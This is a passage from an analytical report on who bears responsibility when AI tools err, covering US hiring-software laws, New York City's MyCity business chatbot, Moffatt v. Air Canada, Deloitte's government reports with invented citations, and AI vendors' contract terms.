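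Better complaint handling will help only applicants who know they have something to complain about. If an employer decides, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover its tool, it will publish no audit and send no notice, so applicants cannot distinguish it from a company that uses no tool. The department would have to look for such employers itself.

### California's rules on agents and records

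California took a different approach in rules that came into force on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to any computational process that makes or helps to make an employment decision. They also define an employer's agent to include anyone who screens applicants on the employer's behalf, even if an automated system does some or all of the screening. A vendor can still argue that it only sold a product and did no screening, but using software to screen applicants does not by itself exempt it.

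The rules also require employers to keep the data from such systems for four years. An applicant may take a year or two to suspect discrimination, and a rejection email is no help if the employer has deleted the scores. The requirement does not settle who must hand over the data, a question that has delayed the plaintiffs suing Workday, but the data should still exist when a court decides.

According to Epstein Becker Green, state agencies may consider whether a company tested its tool for bias. A company that wants credit for testing will have to show someone the results, which puts some pressure on companies that keep their tests confidential. Workday, for example, persuaded a judge that its tests were privileged legal advice.

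The rules do not entitle applicants to notice before a decision. Separate regulations from the state's privacy agency will require notice from 1 January 2027 and, in some cases, give applicants a right to opt out. Those regulations apply when technology replaces human decision-making. Workday and its customers would presumably reply that a recruiter always decides, so whether the regulations apply will depend largely on how closely the recruiter has to look.

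### What Connecticut's law says about blaming the software

Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has provided that the use of an automated tool "shall not be a defense" when someone accuses an employer of discrimination (Connecticut General Assembly, *Public Act No. 26-15*, 2026). The person still has to show that discrimination took place, and the employer can still dispute it. A court may also consider how well and how recently the employer tested for bias, what it found and what it did about it. The statute is therefore more modest than Mills's account, which describes it as removing "the AI made the decision" as a defence and calls this the strictest provision on employers' liability in any state.

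The excuse probably would not have worked often anyway, since federal disparate-impact claims do not depend on what the employer intended. The clause still rules out an argument that an employer might have tried. Because it belongs to a provision on discrimination "by the employer or the employer's agent", an employer would also struggle to avoid responsibility by pointing to a vendor that did the screening. The clause does not address whether the vendor is liable too. Another part of the same section forbids anyone to aid an act of discrimination, which might apply to a vendor, but the new clause does not mention that part.

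Connecticut's notices will do more to identify the vendor. From 1 October 2027, an employer must tell an applicant in writing, before the decision, that it is using an automated tool. The notice must give the tool's trade name, the kinds of personal data it will analyse, the sources of that data and how the tool will assess it. A developer that sold or marketed the tool for employment decisions must give the employer the information it needs to write the notice. The developer can agree to give the notices instead, but only in a binding contract that clearly states which duties it has taken on. An applicant or a regulator could then read the contract to see who was responsible, which nobody had put in writing in many of the chains described so far.

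A trade name is usually enough to find the vendor. Someone who learned that an employer had used "Spotlight" could trace it to Workday with a quick search, but would learn nothing about any other company's model inside it. Developers and employers may also withhold trade secrets, as long as they tell the person they are doing so and on what basis. Applicants cannot sue over a missing notice, because only the attorney general can enforce that part of the law. For violations up to the end of 2027, the attorney general may first give a company 60 days to fix the violation.

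Since 1 January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, but the law doesn't make clear what the notice must say. In May the state's human rights department proposed requiring the notice to name both the product and its developer. It withdrew the proposal on 2 June and had not published another when Epstein Becker Green wrote about it.

### What remains of Colorado's AI Act

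Colorado passed the broadest of these laws in May 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, to assess the risks of systems used for decisions such as hiring, and to notify the people affected. The European Union's AI Act similarly treats hiring systems as high-risk.

Colorado's legislature first postponed the Act from February to June 2026. On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing among other things that it compelled speech and imposed the state's ideology on private AI systems. The US Justice Department joined xAI's side, the first time it had intervened in a case about a state AI law. On 27 April a federal judge suspended enforcement with the agreement of Colorado's attorney general. On 14 May the governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed the Act and replaced it with a narrower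 one.

The new law starts on 1 January 2027. It drops the risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, and concentrates on notices and disclosures. Epstein Becker Green calls the old requirements onerous, and a small employer might well have struggled to assess software it had bought. But an applicant can learn from a notice only that a tool is in use. The assessments would have made somebody look for faults before applicants were rejected, including faults that no single applicant could see.

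Colorado published draft rules for the new law in August and took comments until 26 October. Once the rules are final, xAI has 28 days to ask the court to block the law again. An applicant rejected in Denver in December 2026 has no right to a notice under either version of the law.

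## New York City's business chatbot

From autumn 2023 to early 2026, New York City ran a chatbot that answered business owners' questions about the city's rules, on subjects such as licences, wages and rubbish collection. Some of its answers would have led owners to break the law. The deployer here was a government, whereas in the cases about newspapers, search engines and hiring software, the parties closest to the error were mostly companies, which a court can order to pay. American law makes it much harder to hold a government to its own wrong advice.

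### Who supplied the answers

The chatbot was part of MyCity, a programme to bring the city's services together on one website. The New York City Mayor's Office (2023) announced the chatbot in October 2023 as a way to get "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

Two city agencies shared the work. The Department of Small Business Services supported the content of the business site, and the Office of Technology and Innovation bought the technology, according to New York City's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022*. The technology office also publishes a register of the algorithmic tools that city agencies use, *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025). The chatbot's entry names two vendors: Microsoft, whose Azure cloud service supplied the AI, and EY, a professional services firm. The language model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. In March 2024, the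 co-founder of Nuvalence, a software company, told a panel that the company had also worked on the tool.

An answer about tips could therefore depend on at least six organisations. City staff wrote the web pages, contractors helped build a tool that drew on those pages, Microsoft provided access to OpenAI's model, and the technology office put the tool on an official website. In September 2024 the head of that office told the City Council that the office's staff and a vendor maintained the chatbot together, according to citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024).

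A business owner who found the register would learn more about the chain of vendors than most job applicants in the hiring cases could. But the register does not have to include contract terms, subcontractors or prices, as officials confirmed at another council hearing (citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements*, 2024). The owner could see that Microsoft and EY were involved, but not which, if either, had agreed to check the chatbot's answers.

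### What happened when reporters asked about the law

The Markup, a non-profit news outlet that investigates technology, tested the chatbot and published the results on 29 March 2024 in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*. Three of the wrong answers concerned rules that many owners and landlords deal with:

| Question | The chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
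| Can an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No, although tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes, no city rule forbids it | No, under a law the City Council passed in 2020 |
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, with a minor exception for small buildings where the owner or the owner's family lives |

The answer on tips cited the city's own information on payroll and tip reporting, according to Quartz. Citing an official source makes a wrong answer look checked, and a business owner in a hurry might not open the source.

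The chatbot sometimes gave different answers to the same question. It correctly told one reporter at The Markup that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten of the outlet's staff each asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. Quartz later asked a similar question and got the right answer. This inconsistency makes a complaint hard to prove, because an official who repeats the owner's question may get a correct answer.

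The reporters chose their questions, so their tests cannot show how often the chatbot was wrong. A spokeswoman for the technology office said the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers, which may well be true. The Markup could not establish whether anyone had acted on a false answer, though the head of a restaurant association said a business owner had warned him about inaccuracies.

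Microsoft did not explain the chatbot's fault and declined to answer The Markup's questions about its part in building it. A few days later, a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company was working with city employees to make the answers accurate and keep them to the city's official documents, as Offenhartz (2024) reports in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*.

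### Stronger warnings and fewer answers

The city kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that it was "wrong in some areas" but argued that the way to develop new technology is to release it and fix the problems users find. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called that approach "reckless and irresponsible". Adams's argument would be stronger for a chatbot that recommends restaurants than for one that gives legal advice, because a business owner who gets a wrong answer about wages may not discover the error until a worker complains.

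The city changed the warning first. At launch, the page had described the chatbot as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information", with a small note that it might occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content. After the investigation, the city labelled it a beta product, meaning it was still being tested. The city told users to double-check its answers through the links provided and not to treat them as legal or professional advice, but many answers came without links. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* also reports that when a journalist asked whether the chatbot was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

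The city improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. Visitors eventually had to accept its limitations before they could use it. But in March 2025 the technology office expanded the chatbot to cover general city services, using material from 311, the city's information line.

### The comptroller's audit

The New York City Comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, published an *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* on 30 December 2025. The auditors found that the chatbot still could not give accurate information consistently. It refused a question about business rubbish on the grounds that it covered only city government topics, then answered the same question in detail when they asked again. It gave a useful answer to a question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid", but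 not to one about camps for a "kid 5 year old". The auditors noted that such problems might most affect people who speak English as a second language.

These failures are milder than the confident wrong answers of 2024, because an owner who gets no answer has to look elsewhere. The audit's examples are mostly refusals and inconsistencies, which suggests that the narrower chatbot had become less dangerous as well as less useful, but the auditors did not measure how often it still misstated the law.

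The technology office claimed that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate and that only about 2.25% of responses received negative feedback. The auditors put negative feedback at 71%. The two feedback figures are compatible because they are percentages of different totals. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 of them clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down". Fifty chose "thumbs down", which is 71% of the people who gave an opinion but just over 2% of all the questions.

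Neither percentage is a good measure of accuracy, because an owner wrongly told that taking workers' tips is legal may be satisfied with the answer. Annoyed users are probably more likely to click, so 71% may also overstate dissatisfaction, while 2.25% is correct only if everyone who didn't click was satisfied.

The office calculated its accuracy rate by dividing by the number of prompts it recorded, not the number of questions people asked. Using the number of questions and the office's own count of accurate answers, the auditors got weekly rates between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office also left out answers that it had classed as having "room for improvement".

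The audit made seven recommendations about MyCity, and the office disagreed with all of them. One was to test the chatbot systematically for inaccurate and inconsistent answers. The office said it already did so, but as evidence it supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

The auditors also recommended holding vendors to what they had agreed to deliver. They had asked for project plans and cost estimates that one planning contractor was supposed to produce for the wider MyCity programme, and the office could not show that it had received them. In its reply, printed with the audit (New York City Comptroller, 2025), the office said that a city project manager supervised every contract, that later consultants had made the detailed plans, and that the auditors had focused on one of many vendors. Large software projects do change their plans, so this is a reasonable defence of the missing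 documents, but it does not establish who was supposed to catch a wrong answer to a business owner about tips.

In Bovens's terms, the comptroller was a forum that could question and judge the office, but the office could decline to change anything. The audit's summary, *MyCity Portal Development and Implementation* (2025), records that it did so.

### The shutdown and what the chatbot cost

A member of new mayor Zohran Mamdani's transition team had read the 2024 reporting and suggested the chatbot as a place to save money. Early in 2026 Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it had cost about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice on its page that the beta test had ended, directing visitors to the city's main website, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

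The cost of running the chatbot is unclear, but building its foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000. That is a tiny part of the more than $100 million the city had spent on all of MyCity by October 2025, through more than 120 agreements with about 50 vendors. The larger sum also paid for a childcare portal, which has handled well over 100,000 applications.

Closing the chatbot stopped new errors but did not help people who already had a wrong answer. The technology office said it collected no information identifying users, and the chatbot's page had promised to delete most data within 30 days. Both are sensible ways to protect privacy, but the city could not easily warn the business owners who had been told they could refuse cash, because nobody had a list of them.

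### A café owner who follows the advice

Suppose the owner of a café in Queens asks the chatbot in March 2024 whether she can stop taking cash. It answers that no city rule prevents this. She puts up a "cards only" sign, a customer complains, and the city fines her in June. By then the city has probably deleted the conversation, so she can prove what the chatbot told her only if she took a screenshot.

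She can ask the city to cancel the fine because she did what its website advised. Lawyers call this argument estoppel. Under estoppel, someone who makes a statement cannot go back on it if another person has reasonably relied on it and would be harmed by the reversal. The argument often works between private parties, but rarely against an American government.

The leading federal case is *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (US Supreme Court, 1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, received a disability pension that he would lose if he earned too much. He also drove a school bus part-time. In 1986 he asked a Navy personnel office how much extra work he could take on. The office gave him a form describing the old rule, under which he would lose the pension only after two years above the limit. Congress had shortened the period to one year in 1982. Richmond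 worked overtime, went over the limit and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

Everyone agreed the advice was wrong, but the Supreme Court held that he could not have the money. The Constitution allows payments from the federal Treasury only when a statute authorises them, and this statute forbade the payment. If an employee's mistake could override the statute, the employee would in effect be rewriting the law. The court also feared endless lawsuits over real and imagined bad advice, and thought the government might respond by giving the public less information.

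The café owner's case differs because she wants to avoid a fine rather than obtain public money. The court in *Richmond* expressly left open whether estoppel could ever succeed against the government in other kinds of cases. But the broader federal rule is still against her. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *209. Estoppel*, the government generally cannot be stopped from enforcing public laws, even if private parties suffer hardship.

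New York's courts apply a similar rule, and theirs would govern a city fine. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the state's highest court let the city revoke part of a building permit that officials had issued by mistake, even though the developer had already built in reliance on it. The court added that a diligent developer would have discovered the error. New York courts rarely allow exceptions.

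The rule is harsh on the café owner, but there is a good reason for it. The City Council passed the cash law to protect customers without bank accounts. If the chatbot's answer bound the city, every owner who had asked the question could turn those customers away, and a software error would partly undo the law. Similarly, if the owner kept her workers' tips because the chatbot said she could, the workers would lose money over advice they had no part in.

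That case also involves a second government, because New York State's labour department enforces the rules on tips. Richmond had this problem too, since the board that first rejected his appeal pointed out that the Navy had given him the bad advice, while a different agency ran the pension scheme. A chatbot that covers city, state and federal rules will often answer for agencies that have never seen its answers.

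The owner might instead accept the fine and sue the city for giving careless advice. Congress has barred misrepresentation claims under the law that lets people sue the federal government for its employees' wrongs. In New York, a person who sues a city over a government function generally has to show that the city owed a duty to them in particular, not just to the public. That would be hard to show for a chatbot that anyone could use. She also has no contract with Microsoft, OpenAI or EY. The city could still forgive her fine, and the City Council could pass a law protecting owners who relied on official answers, just as Congress can for federal benefits. Otherwise, she pays for an error that at least six organisations were in a better position to find than she was.

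The Supreme Court's fear of lawsuits is in one way stronger for chatbots, because one wrong answer can reach thousands of people and honouring it could cost far more than honouring one clerk's mistake. But the city can also find such an answer by asking the chatbot common questions before the public does, which costs much less than monitoring thousands of clerks.

### Why Air Canada had to pay

Six weeks before The Markup's investigation appeared, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) for a customer whom the airline's chatbot had misled. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets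 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, which was on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, did not allow applications after travel.

Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and an Air Canada employee admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline still argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal person responsible for its own actions. He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

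Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts. Air Canada had to owe Moffatt a duty of care, and it did because it was selling Moffatt a service. The statement had to be untrue or misleading, and the airline had to have made it carelessly. Moffatt had to have reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada said the right answer was on another page, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

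The decision does not mention who built the chatbot. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, did not have to find the supplier or prove what had gone wrong in its software, because the airline was responsible for the whole chain. If a supplier was at fault, Air Canada could take that up with the supplier.

At the panel in March 2024, the city's commissioner for small businesses, Kevin Kim, said of the Air Canada case, "That can't happen to government." He meant that a government must not lose people's trust, but his remark is also close to the legal position. Air Canada set its own refund policy, and no statute stopped it from paying Moffatt more than the policy allowed. New York City's technology office has no power to let a café ignore the cash law, so its chatbot could not grant that permission by mistake. Air Canada also owed Moffatt a duty as a paying customer, while the café owner was a member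 of the public using a free service.

The ruling has limited weight even against companies. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court. Air Canada also defended itself badly. It relied on its contract terms without producing them and offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked. A well-prepared company might do better, particularly if its terms dealt with wrong answers.

### What a warning changes

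A disclaimer matters in both kinds of case because the injured person must have reasonably relied on the statement. The café owner who asked in early March 2024 could point to the promise of "official NYC Business information". If she had asked in April, the city could have replied that the page told her not to use the answer as legal advice. The stronger warning gave the city a second defence, but the city hardly needed it because she would probably lose in either month.

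A warning like New York's might have been more useful to Air Canada. The decision mentions no warning beside the airline's chatbot, so it does not settle whether one would have changed the outcome. A warning would make a customer's trust look less reasonable. But Rivers rejected the idea that customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another, which is what New York's page asked users to do.

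For the owner, the warning has the same weakness that the Munich judges saw in Google's, because checking every answer would use up the time the chatbot was supposed to save. If she checked only the answers that looked odd, she would miss the one about cash, which looks normal. She also got nothing in exchange for taking the risk, unlike a company that accepts a disclaimer in a contract with another company.

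### Chatbots with prewritten answers

The city was already using a safer design. The Department of Youth and Community Development has run a chatbot since 2020 that gives preset answers about after-school and family programmes. City & State (2026) reports that it runs on Microsoft's language service and handles an average of 2,100 requests a day, roughly as many as the MyCity chatbot received in two months. Los Angeles told the Associated Press in 2024 that its chatbots also relied on closely curated content and did not use large language models.

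With preset answers, the software can still choose the wrong reply, but it cannot invent a rule. Somebody approved each answer before the public saw it, so an official who receives a complaint can find the sentence, correct it for everyone and ask who approved it. However, the chatbot can handle only the questions its staff expected. The department has not published tests showing how often the chatbot picks the wrong reply, so the argument for it is based on its design.

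The city has become better at listing its tools. The technology office's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) covers 86 of them, up from 55 a year earlier, and names the agency, department and any vendor for each. Under the office's guidance, agencies must report public chatbots because information given to the public can affect people's interests. But the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, and the register does not record whether the tools' answers are right. In April 2026, two months after the chatbot went offline, the technology office was still developing its process for assessing AI risks, according to a follow-up audit by the state comptroller reported by Smart Cities Dive.

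## Deloitte's reports for governments in Australia and Canada

At least six organisations were behind an answer from New York City's chatbot. Responsibility is easier to assign when a government buys a report from one consultancy, because a single firm has signed the contract and put its name on the cover. In 2025 outsiders found invented references in two reports that Deloitte, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting networks, had written for governments. Within eight weeks, Australia's employment department got a corrected report, part of its money back and a written apology. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador got corrections, but in March 2026 was still considering whether to seek compensation.

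### The review of Australia's welfare penalties

Australia uses a partly automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, to penalise people on welfare who miss obligations such as appointments. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to check whether the software followed the law and official policy. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

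Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that some of the sources did not exist and alerted journalists, according to Fortune (2025). On 22 August a reporter sent a list of false references to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), which later released the list with its letters to Deloitte. Two of the references were books credited to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had written only blog posts with similar titles. An article credited to Carolyn Adams did not seem to exist either. Terry Carney's article was real, but Deloitte had changed its title and cited it to support modular software design. Carney had actually argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

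The report also contained an invented quotation from Deanna Amato's court case over "robo-debt", an earlier scheme in which the government unlawfully used automated calculations to claim debts from people on welfare. The error matters because the report was a review of whether an automated welfare system obeys the law.

### Which AI tools Deloitte used

Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) has released. The employment department had agreed to one AI tool, for analysing the computer code behind the penalties. Just before delivering the report, Deloitte's team used two other AI tools to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to complete and format the citations.

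| Tool | Model | Whose account hosted it | Task | Had the department agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for code analysis | GPT-4o | The department's, on Microsoft's Azure cloud service | Analysing the code | Yes |
| MyAssist | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | Deloitte's private cloud | Court summary and citations | No |
| ChatGPT | Not stated | Not stated | Court summary and citations | No |

Whoever controls an account can usually decide what records to keep and who may read them. The department could have logged the prompts Deloitte's staff entered into the code tool and the responses. It could not do this with MyAssist, which Deloitte hosts privately so outsiders cannot read the prompts or responses. Private hosting protects clients' confidential information, but it also meant the department had to rely on Deloitte to find out what had gone wrong. Deloitte did not specify which of the two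 unapproved tools had invented the books.

Deloitte's explanation is plausible for Crawford's books, since a language model asked to complete a reference to a blog post might well add a publisher and page numbers. It is less plausible for Carney's article, because formatting can garble a title but doesn't explain why an article about welfare conditions was cited for a claim about software design.

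### Late disclosure and a partial refund

Deloitte's staff apologised to the employment department immediately, but they described the errors as badly transcribed references and did not mention AI. The firm told the Department of Finance, which manages the government's list of approved consultants, that it had informed the employment department of the cause. Tania Rishniw, the deputy secretary handling the matter, wrote to Deloitte that it had not done so and asked it to correct the record.

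The corrected report appeared online on 3 October. Its methodology section now disclosed the code tool on the department's account, the only use of AI the department had approved. Deloitte listed no disclosure of MyAssist or ChatGPT in its covering letter. The notice on the department's website, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), mentioned only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Readers could easily conclude that the code tool had invented the books. Rudge called the disclosure a confession that Deloitte had used AI for "a core analytical task", according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of an Australian Financial Review article.

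Rishniw also asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11 including tax, because the department had agreed to pay it for a report of professional quality. Deloitte repaid it. AusTender, the government's contract register, originally valued the contract at about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, so the department recovered about 22% of the price. The $290,000 in Fortune's report is the full price in US dollars, not the refund. The Australian Greens (2025) called the refund "measly" in a press release. The refund amount came from the payment schedule, and nobody had calculated what the errors cost.

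In a letter of 14 October, Deloitte's Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to the department and the government and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This is hard to reconcile with the letter of 2 September, in which Deloitte said that staff had reviewed MyAssist's output in line with the firm's policies but had missed some errors. The September letter did not mention any review of ChatGPT's output.

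By December the partner responsible for the report was leaving the firm, according to Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a repost of another Australian Financial Review article. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, objected that removing "one bad apple" would not change the firm's culture. Still, the blame reached someone who could have ordered a check of the footnotes and who had more authority than the freelance writer of "Heat Index".

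### The health workforce plan in Newfoundland and Labrador

The Canadian report was larger and more expensive. In March 2023, Newfoundland and Labrador awarded Deloitte a C$1.1 million contract for a plan to recruit and keep health workers (Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, *Health Human Resources Plan to Improve System Underway as Contract Awarded*, 2023). The province ended up paying about C$1.6 million, including tax. The plan, published in May 2025, forecast the need for workers in 21 occupations over ten years and made more than 100 recommendations.

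In November 2025, The Independent, a local news outlet, found that Deloitte's healthcare report for Newfoundland and Labrador contained at least four citations to papers that did not exist or could not be traced (*Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.*). Deloitte had cited one of these papers for the claim that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting and training replacements. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor named as a co-author, said that her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for it. Another supposed author, Gail Tomblin Murphy, had worked with only three of her six listed co-authors.

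Deloitte Canada said it had "selectively used" AI to support a small number of citations and had not used it to write the report, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The company did not answer questions about what this meant, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds defend $1.1-million Deloitte contract for AI advice after firm admitted mistakes* (2025). The public therefore doesn't know which model generated the fake papers or whose account Deloitte's staff used. The 2023 contract had no provisions on AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026).

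### Why one contractor was easier to deal with

Rishniw telephoned Deloitte at 1:24 on the afternoon the reporter's questions arrived, then emailed 17 minutes later to ask for an answer by the end of the day. She knew which company was responsible because Deloitte had promised the finished report. Its client had no need to pursue OpenAI or Microsoft, even though Deloitte, like the city's contractors in New York, had built on OpenAI's models. Deloitte also had reason to cooperate because it wanted more government work. The official copy was on one website, where the department could replace it, whereas only King Features knew which newspapers had bought its supplement.

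Newfoundland and Labrador's ten-year education plan, the Education Accord, also contained AI-generated references. Its two authors said the errors had probably got in after they submitted their draft to the government, and in November 2025 the education department seemed to confirm this. A reader who went only by the authors' names would have blamed the wrong people.

Separate companies share the Deloitte name, which complicated a complaint about the health plan. Chris Bruce, a resident of the province, complained to the body that regulates accountants there. Brake (2026) reports in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* that the regulator first decided to investigate, then found in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction, because it oversees Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm, and the province had hired Deloitte Inc., the consulting company. The province could still enforce its contract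 with Deloitte Inc., but Bruce had no contract to enforce, and no other body might have judged his complaint.

The client may also be a poor judge of the report, because it has published it and would be embarrassed to withdraw it. Brake obtained emails in which provincial staff recorded that Deloitte had approved a draft press statement about the false citations and requested a small edit. The health department says it consulted Deloitte only about the timing of the firm's review, and the minister eventually sent her own statement.

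### Whether the findings stood

Deloitte told both governments that the corrections did not affect its findings. Accounting Times reports that the Australian department agreed, saying the review's substance and all its recommendations were unchanged. The Canadian health department said that the plan's long-term value lay in its forecasting model, which the false citations did not affect.

Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations of a report produced in this way. He relied partly on the disclosure of the code tool, which Deloitte had used for a different task from the citations. An invented law book does not make the code analysis unsound. But the false references show that the firm's checks failed, and outsiders cannot easily inspect the code analysis to see whether they failed there too.

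The corrections strengthened the critics' case. Karp reported in the Australian Financial Review that the reissued report contained new citation errors. Two academics doubted that their work was relevant to the points it was now cited to support, and were concerned that Deloitte had simply replaced nonexistent works with real ones. If a firm can replace a claim's source without changing the claim, the claim probably never depended on the source. It may still be true, but the client paid for advice based on evidence. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published another corrected version on 3 February 2026.

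In Canada the answer depends on the finding. A forecast of how many nurses the province will need can still be sound without MacLeod's supposed paper. But the evidence Deloitte cited for the claim that retention payments save money no longer supports it, and a government deciding whether to make such payments would need other evidence.

### What the refund left out

The Australian refund went to the department. People on welfare might also suffer if officials relied on bad advice about the penalties, although there is no evidence anyone lost a payment because of the false references. Anyone harmed this way would have trouble claiming against Deloitte. In its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), which accompanied the final report, Deloitte said it had written the document solely for the government and accepted "no duty of care to any other person or entity". A court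 might not treat that disclaimer as decisive, but a claimant would also have to show that a particular error led to a government decision that caused a particular loss. A nurse in Newfoundland whose hospital stayed short-staffed would face the same difficulty.

Crawford, MacLeod and the other researchers had not lost money, but Deloitte had used their reputations to support claims they had not made. Gorton addressed her apology to the department and the government. Correcting the official copy removes its false attributions, but earlier copies may still circulate, and another writer may trust the government report and cite a paper that does not exist.

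### New rules on consultants' use of AI

Australia's Department of Finance has since changed the forms that agencies use to hire consultants. An agency must now either consent to AI or forbid it, the department told suppliers in a notice. If the agency consents, the consultant must say which systems it will use and how, use only those the agency approves, check their output and keep detailed records. The government also planned a clause stating that consultants remain fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*.

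Under these terms, using MyAssist for the citations without approval would have breached the contract and strengthened the department's case for a larger refund. The terms might not have prevented the errors, since Deloitte's own policy already required staff to tell the client about their use of AI, and the firm acknowledged that they had not followed it.

Separate model clauses for Australian agencies apply further up the supply chain. *The DTA's model AI clauses*, a guide by the law firm Mallesons, explains that if a buyer bans an AI system, the supplier must keep it out of its whole supply chain, including companies it deals with only indirectly. But the supplier must provide records only while it is using AI for the job, unless the buyer asks for a longer period. In Deloitte's case, the reporter asked about the references seven weeks after the final report.

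Newfoundland and Labrador changed its contract templates on 2 December 2025, ten days after the first news report, and added further safeguards in January. Bidders must declare every intended or potential use of AI, and the province can audit that use or order a supplier to restrict it, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. Canada's federal procurement department also began requiring suppliers to identify AI use in advance. In March 2026, Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia still had no such provisions.

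There is little evidence yet of how agencies apply the new terms. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) reminds them that excluding AI could make a project slower and more expensive. It also says the department judges consultants' work largely by surveying the agencies that hired them. These surveys won't reveal false footnotes that an agency never checked. Robert Shepherd, a professor of public management at Carleton University in Ottawa, told The Canadian Press that governments should fact-check consultants' reports themselves and make the firms prove that they did the research.

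The Department of Finance did use its existing powers. It asked every agency that had hired Deloitte in the previous year about the firm's work, and began reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). On 3 December 2025, Finance was still investigating whether Deloitte had broken the government's code of conduct for suppliers. If it had, the employment department could ask for more money back. The government's regular reports to the Senate may not reveal the outcome because, according to a Department of Finance briefing, they list breaches of the code only for consultancies worth A$2 million or more. Deloitte's contract was worth less than a quarter of that.

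## Supplier contracts, insurance and who can prevent an error most cheaply

Australia's employment department recovered part of its money because Deloitte had agreed to deliver a report of professional quality. Companies that sell AI models and writing tools rarely make a similar promise about their software's output. Their standard terms make the customer responsible for checking it and usually limit claims to about a year's fees.

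### What model providers and vendors promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, make no contractual promise (warranty) that outputs are accurate or complete. Customers must decide whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it first. They must also tell their own users not to rely on an output's factual claims without checking them. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 similarly made customers "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy of outputs. The agreement that replaced it on 1 January 2026 still limits claims to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

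One step downstream, the *Software as a Service Agreement* (2025) of Jasper, which sells AI writing software, warrants that the software will work broadly as its documentation describes. If Jasper cannot fix a fault within 30 days, either side can end the contract and Jasper refunds the fees for the remaining period. A false sentence would probably not breach that warranty, because a writing tool's documentation is unlikely to guarantee that the tool's output is true.

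| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Jasper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise that output is accurate | None | None (2025 agreement) | None |
| Who must check the output | Customer | Customer (2025 agreement) | Not stated in the main agreement |
| Copyright claims against the customer that the company covers | Claims over output | Claims over output | Claims over the software, but not its output |
| Most the company will pay on other claims | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, or three times that for failures of data security |

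Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* disclaims all liability for what happens if a customer fails to review output. IPsoft tells customers that it has not tested or verified outputs, and it does not cover copyright claims over them.

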